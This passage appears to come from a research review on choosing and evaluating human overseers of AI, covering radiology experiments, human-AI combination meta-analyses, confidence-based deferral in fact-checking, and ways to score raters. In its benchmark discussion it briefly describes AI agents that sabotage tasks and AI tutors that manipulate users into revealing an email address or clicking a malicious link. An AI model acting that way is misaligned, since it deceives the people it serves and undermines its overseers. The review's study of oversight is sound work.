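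Yu and colleagues tried to predict these differences from three facts that a hospital would know: whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in the chest, or had used AI tools before. None of them helped, alone or in combination. The half of radiologists that the combined model predicted would benefit more reduced their error by 0.07 points, while the other half reduced theirs by 0.09. The actual benefits varied enough that a perfect prediction would have split the radiologists into halves that differed by 0.83 points.

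Solo skill did not reliably predict the gain either. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same cases, but the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases, as Caplin and colleagues had done with photographs. Using the same cases is misleading because radiologists who happen to do badly without the AI will look unskilled, and will probably do better on those cases with the AI even if it is useless, since their bad luck is unlikely to repeat. Anyone who tests overseers before and after giving them an AI could make this mistake.

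*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, November 2026), by one of Caplin's co-authors, tested whether calibration also matters for radiologists, using all 227 with available data. The AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate alone gained 0.69 points less from the AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues, while those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. Both results were statistically significant and in the same direction as those from the experiment with faces.

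But the result for calibration is fragile. It is not significant in a group of 140 radiologists that approximates Yu and colleagues' sample, or under another common definition of calibration. The experiment had three designs, and only one shows a significant effect on its own. In that design, radiologists always saw the AI's predictions on their second look at a case, so the extra look may also have helped. Martin did not register the analysis in advance.

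Calibration alone did not predict which radiologists gained. The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so well-calibrated radiologists were usually also accurate and had less to gain, which offset the benefit of calibration. This need not worry a hospital that wants the best final diagnoses, because accurate, well-calibrated radiologists may still make them.

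Two meta-analyses from 2026 give mixed evidence on seniority. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior clinicians with AI, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may explain the result. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found that AI assistance did not significantly improve how either junior or senior radiologists read three-dimensional breast X-rays.

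Radiologists also differ widely outside experiments. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. The average rejection rate fell from 30% to 12% by the second year. This shows that people accept more of an AI's output as they get used to it, but not that they get better at telling its correct flags from its false alarms, which is what a hospital would want from experience.

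### Which traits are worth testing for?

Solo skill remains one of the better criteria, even though it is a poor guide to who gains from AI. Riedl and Weidmann's estimates allow a rough comparison between solo skill and perspective-taking. If a pool of candidates would average 75% with the AI, hiring only from the top half on an accurate test of solo ability would raise the average to about 80%. Hiring from the top half on perspective-taking would raise it to about 77%, because the correlation between that score and the extra skill was only 0.22. A better measure of perspective-taking might narrow the difference.

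| Trait | Link with results alongside an AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solo skill at the task | Positive, but weaker than when people work alone | Moderate: two experiments with different tasks |
| Calibration | Positive among people of equal skill | Moderate for age-guessing, weak for radiologists |
| Perspective-taking | Positive | Weak: one study of chatbot users, plus an analogy with human teams |
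| Experience or seniority | Unclear, and no reliable link with gains | Weak: one large experiment and two mixed meta-analyses |
| IQ | Almost none beyond skill and calibration | Weak: one experiment |
| Deference to the AI | Depends on how often the AI is wrong | Moderate that people differ, but no case for selecting on it |

A recruiter can measure the first two traits with one test by asking candidates how sure they are of each answer. The recruiter can then compare each candidate's average confidence with their score, and check whether they were less sure of the answers they got wrong.

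None of these studies tested whether people chosen for a trait do better than people chosen in some other way. All but the radiology research used volunteers on tasks very different from professional oversight, and in the radiology research the AI barely improved the average result. A trial with the actual AI is therefore probably a safer way to choose an overseer than any trait in the table.

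## Where do human raters still add to an AI's judgement?

Choosing overseers carefully helps little if people have nothing to add to the AI's judgement on the task. In hundreds of experiments comparing people, AI and the two together, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It is therefore useful to ask which cases people still help with.

### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed differences in average scores in standard deviations (*g*). People did much better with an AI than without one (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

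The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54), so the average participant's joint contribution was negative. Two experiments with the same design and equally accurate AIs show the contrast:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
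|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their systems work, and recommends randomised trials comparing people alone, AI alone and both together.

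*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering only generative AI, found a similar pattern. It used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in these, people and AI together again did worse than whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The combination did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

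People in these experiments also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which some participants saw the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone if people got no such feedback (*g* = −0.31), and apparently better if they did (*g* = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this is only a hint that explanations help people who can find out when the explanations are wrong.

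### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divided the cases between human raters and an AI. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

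The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs agreed, the confidence was 91%.

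The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were 475 people from an online platform, selected for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Letting the majority vote decide every sentence would therefore have lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with the AI alone.

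On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The totals imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. So the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the sentences it was unsure about, while people's was only about 11 points lower.

The resulting rule is to accept the AI's answer when its confidence is above 62% and otherwise use the human majority. The table shows the number of sentences judged correctly, rounded to whole numbers. In the last row, the raters saw evidence that the AI had found.

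| | 1,638 sure sentences | 280 unsure sentences | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People decide the unsure ones | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People with evidence decide them | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

Jain and colleagues report 91.3% for the last row, and the small difference comes from rounding. The same result follows from a short formula:

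gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here the share is 280/1,918, or 14.6%. Without help, people were 10.8 points better than the AI on these sentences, which gives a gain of 1.6 points. With evidence, they were 24 points better, which gives a gain of 3.5 points. As with overseers A and B, people's accuracy on the cases the AI keeps doesn't affect the result.

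The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested whether an AI can help people with cases on which it does worse than they do. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right on the 280 unsure sentences.

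| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they over-relied on it and did much worse than raters who had no help. Accepting a verdict with reasons takes less effort than checking it, while quotes leave the rater to draw the conclusion. Quotes may also be useful when the verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

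Showing the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, while a verdict by itself had no clear effect. One reason may be that a score of 60% still makes the verdict look more likely right than wrong, and raters may not realise that their own judgement is right 67% of the time on such sentences.

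Every version warned raters that the AI's output could be misleading, and the researchers offered some raters double pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much. Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This prevented over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%, perhaps because the text was so long that raters ignored it.

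Whether to show people the AI's verdict depends on which cases they receive. In the table, adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence gains about 7 points when the AI is right and loses 19 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right on more than about 74% of cases. On the unsure sentences, the AI was right on 60.5%. Help that works well on an ordinary mix of cases can therefore fail when a system sends people only the hard ones.

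To get the 91.3%, the researchers ran the evidence version again with more people so that they could take a majority vote. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the unsure sentences, and the majority on 84.5%. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% can't all be attributed to the evidence, because this run was open to people who had taken part before, while the raters behind the 89.3% were newer to the task. A fairer estimate comes from the groups that worked at the same time, where evidence improved individual accuracy by 6 points. A 6-point gain on 14.6% of the sentences would raise the total by about 0.9 points.

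### When raters get better

In a third round, raters from the same pool again worked without help. Their individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending them the low-confidence sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, a percentage point higher than in the first round.

The AI's help no longer improved on this. Total accuracy was 90.5% with search results and quotes, which was not a significant difference. It was 89.3% with the reasoning and verdict added, and 88.9% with the confidence score as well. On the unsure sentences, giving all of this help lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

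A practised rater can probably find much of the evidence without the AI, so the quotes add less. The AI's verdicts had not improved, so a rater who followed them now gave up a better judgement of their own. Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice on this and similar tasks, though more capable people may also have been more likely to return. Either way, an organisation can't assume that help designed for new raters will suit experienced ones.

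### A wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain also directed a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, in which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the same approach on other kinds of work. They took 1,886 questions from nine sources and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of that source's questions right. Unlike in the first study, they set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured accuracy on the other 952.

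The table compares the AI with the majority of three people, and with the best rule for dividing the questions between the AI and the people. Under this rule, the human answer counted only if the AI's confidence was low and the people's was high.

| Task | Questions | People | AI | Divided by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
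| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Deception: manipulative tutors (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Deception: sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Deception: defending false claims (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
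| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The 0.4-point gain amounts to four questions, three about facts and one about science. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

People could add less here than in the fact-checking study, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. A rule that found all of these questions would still have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence didn't show which questions these were, so most of the possible gain was lost.

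This was worst on the deception tasks, where people and the AI read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and judged whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Across the whole benchmark, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On the deception tasks, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Rescaling can't fix this, because it can lower an overconfident AI's scores but can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

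Yet human and AI errors differed most on the deception tasks. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when a tutor manipulated a user into revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. On SHADE-Arena, only one of the two was right in 60% of cases. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing such cases by kind of threat instead of confidence, but they have not tested this, and the pattern comes from a small number of examples.

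They also tried two forms of help on the questions where the AI was least sure. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. In the latter cases, people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

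In the other, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person, and combined the answers. This helped with fact lookup, raising the majority's accuracy from 45% to 55%, because a person can look up each fact separately. On the deception tasks, this method got all 17 cases wrong. In one of them, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening. The AI's ten smaller questions were about weeds, plants and cats, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

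Neither form of help raised the total above 69.3%. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have contributed more, especially on the science questions. The results come from a single, fairly weak model. Nobody knows whether a stronger model's confidence would be a clearer sign of where its errors are.

### Why honest probabilities are not enough

The two studies suggest that people add to an AI's judgement when they and the AI make different errors and a visible sign, such as low confidence, shows where those errors are. If good confidence scores were enough by themselves, each side could state how sure it was, and a simple rule could combine their judgements.

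Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in general. They assume that every member of a team is perfectly calibrated, in a stricter sense than in the age-guessing experiment. Of all the cases to which a member gives a probability of 80%, for example, exactly 80% turn out to be true. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule is never to do worse than the *least* accurate member in any situation, it must always follow the same member, except in ties at exactly 50% and cases where another member is completely certain.

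In one example of what can go wrong, a person and an AI judge 32 claims, and the rule is to follow the more confident of the two, meaning the one whose probability is further from 50%.

| Number of claims | Truth | AI's probability of "true" | Person's probability of "true" | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | False | 80% | 25% | True (wrong) |
| 12 | True | 80% | 100% | True |
| 1 | True | 100% | 25% | True |
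| 3 | False | 25% | 80% | True (wrong) |
| 12 | True | 100% | 80% | True |
| 1 | True | 25% | 100% | True |

The AI and the person are both perfectly calibrated. The AI gives 80% to 15 claims, of which 12 are true, and 25% to four claims, of which one is true. The same goes for the person. Each gets 28 of the 32 claims right alone, but the rule gets only 26 right. Averaging the two probabilities does no better.

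The rule wrongly overrules the person in the top half of the table, where it does no better than the AI, and wrongly overrules the AI in the bottom half, where it does no better than the person. Over the whole table, it therefore does worse than either of them. Peng and colleagues use the same approach in their proof, which covers any rule that sometimes overrules each member. For each member, they build a set of cases in which overruling that member is a mistake, then they mix the sets.

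Calibration is measured across all of a member's cases, so it may not hold for the cases on which the other member disagrees. All 32 claims that the AI rates at 80% and the person at 25% are false. Someone with records of both sides' answers and the truth would notice this, answer "false" to those claims, and get them all right. Such joint records are one way to make a combination reliable. The other is for the two sides' errors to be independent, which an organisation can't usually guarantee.

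The theorem rules out a guaranteed gain, but a rule can still work very well on one task and fail on another. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If the goal is a probability with a small squared error, averaging never does worse than the least accurate member. The DeepMind rule succeeded because the researchers had joint records measuring how well people did on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and did not assume that people would do better on them. An organisation that copies the 62% threshold without this measurement has no reason to expect the same result.

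The one remaining safe arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide every case unless the other is completely certain. This works only if that certainty is never mistaken, since even well-calibrated 95% confidence can be misleading on the cases where the two disagree.

### How a weaker judge can improve a team

A person can improve a team even if the AI is more accurate overall, provided that the rule for combining their answers gives more weight to whoever is surer and that both are more accurate when they are sure. Suppose an AI is sure of half its answers and is right 95% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure, for an average of 80%. A person is also sure of half their answers and is right 90% of the time when sure and 50% when unsure, for an average of 70%. If the two are independent, the person is sure and the AI unsure in a quarter of cases. Following the person in those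 cases raises accuracy on them from 65% to 90%, and the team's overall accuracy from 80% to about 86%. The person would add nothing if they were sure only when the AI was also sure.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this idea on predictions of research results. The task was to pick the original summary of a neuroscience paper over a version in which GPT-4 had changed the findings, and there were 100 such pairs. 171 neuroscience experts judged about three pairs each and rated their confidence on a slider. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 did the same task. Each model picked the version whose wording it could predict better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

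To combine the answers, they used a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w_H·x_H + w_M·x_M

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they picked the first version and negative if they picked the second, and x_M is the same for the model. The weights *w* come from past cases, so a teammate whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy gets a small weight. The probability that the first version is the original is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose w₀ is 0, a confident expert contributes +1.8, and a less confident model contributes −1.2. The score is then 0.6 and the probability is 65%, so the team picks the first version. Each additional teammate adds one term to the sum.

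The researchers set the weights using 99 of the summaries, tested the team on the remaining one, and repeated this for every summary. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human to any of the seven possible teams of models improved the team's accuracy. Both the humans and the models tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. Summaries that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other models too, but the experts tended to have difficulty with different ones.

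The conditions favoured human raters, however. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which people were not far behind the AIs, and models that were not the best available. They point out that a much better AI would leave less room for people to contribute. The seven teams also used the same human answers, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Still, the weights came from joint records, which Peng and colleagues' theorem suggests a reliable rule needs, and the study shows that an expert can be worth having on a team with slightly better AIs.

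### Choosing cases, not people

All three of these studies chose which cases people should influence, or how much influence they should have, but none chose people by what they added to the AI. The DeepMind rule treats all raters as interchangeable, unlike Paat and Shen's algorithm, which picks different experts for each image. In the neuroscience study, the "human" on the team was a different expert from one answer to the next.

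It would have been hard to choose raters using this data. In the first DeepMind experiment, the analysis used at most 28 sentences per rater. On average, only about four of those would be among the 280 that the system left to people, which is far too few to tell good raters from lucky ones.

The DeepMind experiments indirectly suggest that a hiring test for such a system should mainly use sentences the AI is unsure about and give candidates the same help they would have at work.

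## How can one overseer's contribution be measured?

A hiring test made of cases the AI is unsure about still needs a way to score a candidate's answers. Researchers have several methods for measuring what human judgement adds to an AI, but most treat people as a group or compare AI designs, so they need some adaptation to compare individual overseers. Every method is also limited because one person rarely judges enough cases.

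### The joint score with and without the person

The most direct method is to run the joint system on cases with known answers, once with the overseer and once without, and subtract the second score from the first. If the rule sends people the deferred cases without showing them the AI's output, an organisation can calculate this afterwards from recorded answers. If overseers see the AI's answer first, the organisation has to record what they do with that answer. The test cases should be different from those used to set the rule's confidence threshold.

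An overseer who has the final say affects the result only through the answers they change. Suppose someone reviews 200 AI answers and changes 30 of them, 20 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Their contribution to joint accuracy is a net 10 correct answers in 200, or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, which includes zero, so 200 cases are not quite enough to tell whether this person helps.

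An overseer's measured contribution depends on what the joint score is compared with. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an organisation should keep a human-AI workflow only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed 8,723 judgements of X-rays and skin lesions in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital that only compared clinicians with and without AI would have missed that their joint contribution was negative. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, the AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tests, people alone passed 18.89%, and both together passed 31.11%.

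A low joint score also doesn't show whether the overseer knows nothing useful or the rule fails to use what the overseer knows. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the potential for complementarity from the effect a team achieves. The next two methods measure only the potential.

### Does the person know anything the AI doesn't?

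Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. If two patients look identical to the algorithm, and the doctor knows nothing more about them, it shouldn't matter which of the doctor's two decisions goes with which patient. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so.
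2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two judgements.
3. Count the errors after the swaps.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the swapped judgements do as well as the real ones.

If they rarely do, the experts' judgements predict the truth beyond what the recorded facts can.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals often use a risk score based on nine facts about such patients. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. The doctors were deliberately cautious, admitting 99% of the patients who turned out to need it, compared with 73% under the simple rule. Yet among 500 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would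 have added an error in 21 pairs and removed one in only 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so the doctors knew something the score did not include, possibly whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

The test does not measure how much this knowledge is worth. It also pooled all the doctors, and 477 of the 500 pairs were uninformative because swapping made no difference to the number of errors. A single overseer would need a long record to produce even a few informative pairs. Pairing is also harder when the AI works from images or long texts, since no two are alike. An organisation can avoid this problem by pairing cases on the AI's own prediction, and the method then tests whether people add anything to that particular AI.

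### How much is the information worth?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, put a number on it. Let *D* be the decisions already available and *V* a new source of information. The value of the new source is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

where R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome. (ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value.) To evaluate an overseer, *D* is the AI's answers and *V* is the overseer's judgements. In practice, an analyst trains one model to predict the truth from the AI's answers and another to predict it from both sets of answers. For each case, the analyst finds the best action according to each model, then averages the difference in payoff. The models should be tested on cases they were not trained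 on, or they will find patterns that are only luck.

This value is a ceiling, because real systems seldom use information ideally. Suppose a third candidate for A and B's overseer job gets only 4 of the 20 unsure cases right, and all the cases are yes-or-no questions. Letting this person decide those cases would lower the joint score by 6. But an ideal decision-maker would reverse each of the person's answers, so the value of their information is +6, the same as B's.

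Guo and colleagues' own results show how far practice can fall short of potential. In data on spotting faked videos, an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and people's judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final decisions carried only about 30%. In an experiment on house prices, 421 people worked with one of two equally accurate AIs. By the formula, one AI could cut people's percentage error by 4.6 points and the other by 2.0, beyond what people could achieve by making the best use of what they already knew. The errors actually fell by 6.2 and 6.0 points, so the formula ranked the AIs correctly, but the gap between them was 0.2 points rather than 2.6.

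### One curve for people and for AI designs

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure what people do with an AI's output instead of what an ideal decision-maker could do. Their measure is a single curve, V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that the answer is "true". The AI's probabilities have to be calibrated, so that the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

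To estimate the curve, they had 1,501 people check 30 statements each with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| AI's probability of "true" | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, so the best rule gives them those statements and leaves the rest to the AI. Their joint contribution is the average, over all statements, of

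max(0, V(x) − max(x, 1 − x))

The curve predicted a joint accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. When 2,000 new people tried the rule, joint accuracy was 74.9%. Agarwal and colleagues tested four other arrangements, and all the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results.

Economists call such a curve a *sufficient statistic*, because a designer who has it needs to know nothing else about how people think. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message implies, not on the message's wording or how the AI arrived at it. The assumption held only approximately. People who saw no AI output did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people.

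The method can compare people as well as AI designs, by estimating a separate curve for each person or group. Agarwal and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how far each person had beaten the AI's expected accuracy on the first half of their statements, then estimated each group's curve from the remaining statements. The predicted joint accuracy was 76.5% for the better group and 74.0% for the other, which puts their joint contributions at about 3.2 and 0.7 points. Splitting people by how often they looked things up worked almost as well (76.3% and 74.3%). Giving each group its own rule added at most 0.3 points, so in this setting an organisation's choice of people matters more than adapting the rule to them.

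This is probably the best available evidence that joint contribution is a lasting property of people, at least over a session of 30 statements. However, the accuracies are predicted from the curves, and nobody has tried hiring only the better half. Each half also had hundreds of members, while one person's 30 answers, fewer than half of them in the range where people help, are far too few to draw a curve.

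### Scoring raters without right answers

All these methods need the correct answer, which is often unavailable for the hard cases that reach overseers. *Peer prediction* uses other people's answers instead. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores one participant's answer by how well it helps an expert predict another participant's answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers reflect the truth, so they help predict other answers that also reflect it.

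Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that a second rater will call an AI's output unsafe, then raises this to 80% after reading the first rater's answer. If the second rater does call it unsafe, the first rater earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the second rater calls it safe, the first rater loses 0.92, because the expert's probability for that answer fell from 50% to 20%.

The participants in that work were language models, so it doesn't show how well the method would pick out good human raters. The method may also give the most useful person on the team a low score, because an overseer who is the only one to notice a security flaw doesn't help predict what the others will write. And if the AI's answer already helps predict everyone's, a rater who repeats it looks informative. An organisation could fix this last problem by showing the expert the AI's answer first, so that raters earn credit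 only for what they add to it.

### How a score can rise without better decisions

An overseer's opinion can be informative without affecting the decision. Suppose an AI puts the chance that an action is dangerous at 60%, and an overseer's opinion moves this to either 40% or 80%, equally often. If wrongly blocking an action is as bad as wrongly allowing one, the organisation should block whenever the chance is above 50%. The overseer changes the decision half the time and prevents an average of one mistake per ten cases. But if wrongly allowing an action is five times as bad, the organisation should block whenever the chance is above one in six. It will block at 40%, 60% and 80%, so the overseer's opinion has no value for this decision.

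Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call the missing quantity *boundary regret*, which is how much worse it would be to stick with the AI's decision after hearing the person's opinion. They proved that its average equals the value of consulting the person. They applied it to five radiologists judging 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gives 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When all right answers counted equally, the radiologists' extra information came with better decisions in all 25. When correctly ruling out a condition counted five times as much as correctly finding it, the radiologists' information was unchanged, but the estimated value of consulting them was zero in 18 of the 25.

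Guo and colleagues' formula takes this into account if the payoff describes the real decision, but not if it rewards any improvement in a probability, as in their examples with X-rays and faked videos.

A rater can also inflate some scores deliberately. A rater who can see the AI's answer can copy it to appear more accurate. If an organisation pays raters for improving on their own solo scores, they can earn more by doing badly alone. In peer prediction, raters could agree to judge by something irrelevant, such as the length of the output, and their answers would predict each other perfectly. A joint score on randomly assigned cases is harder to inflate, because a rater can only raise it by making the result match the reference labels more often.

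### How many cases does it take?

Suppose one candidate is right on 70% of the deferred cases and another on 80%. The number of cases each must judge for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

If the AI defers 15% of cases, as it did in the DeepMind fact-checking study, each candidate would have to work through more than 1,900 ordinary cases. At that rate, a rater who labels 42 items labels about six deferred ones. On six cases, the better candidate scores higher 53% of the time, ties 25% of the time and scores lower 23% of the time. If 100 raters were each right 75% of the time, about 18 of them would get all six right by luck.

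But an organisation that has to hire one of the two candidates only needs to pick the better one more often than a coin toss would, which doesn't require statistical significance.

| Deferred cases per candidate | Ordinary cases needed | Chance of picking the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 65% |
| 30 | 200 | 82% |
| 100 | 670 | 95% |
| 290 | 1,930 | 99.7% |

It also takes fewer cases to show that an overseer is useful than to rank two useful overseers. If B's errors on the unsure cases are independent of the AI's, then by Khosravi and Huo's formula, about 230 ordinary cases would be enough to show that the joint system with overseer B beats both B alone and the AI alone. Nearly all of those cases are needed for the comparison with the AI, while the comparison with B would take only about 32.

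The simplest remedy for small samples is to test the rater only on deferred cases, so that all 42 items give useful answers instead of only six. If the organisation also wants to know how the rater does on the full mix of cases, it can choose cases at random with known probabilities and weight each answer by the inverse of its case's probability, so an answer to a case that had a 20% chance of selection counts five times.

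Khosravi and Huo proved how best to set such probabilities for repeating tasks with the human alone or the AI alone. The probability should rise with the square root of how unpredictable the result is (measured by its expected squared error) and fall with the square root of the cost. A task that costs four times as much should therefore have half the chance of selection. The rule also gives higher probabilities to whichever comparison is harder to settle. When one comparison was clearly harder, 77% of simulations using the rule established that the joint system was better than both alternatives, compared with 65% using a standard method. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the rule did worse than the standard method (39% compared with 44%).

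But a test full of hard cases may change how people behave. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the curve predicts that people would be right on 65.3% of one set of delegated statements if they knew how many of them were true. People who knew only the share of true statements in the whole database were right on 61.2%. Candidates should therefore know what kind of cases they are getting, as they would at work.

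### More raters or more cases per rater?

Another remedy is to combine each rater's score with the group's. Suppose that raters' true accuracy on deferred cases averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best estimate for one rater is a weighted average of their own score and the group's, and after *n* cases the weight on their own score is

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.75 × 0.25 / n)

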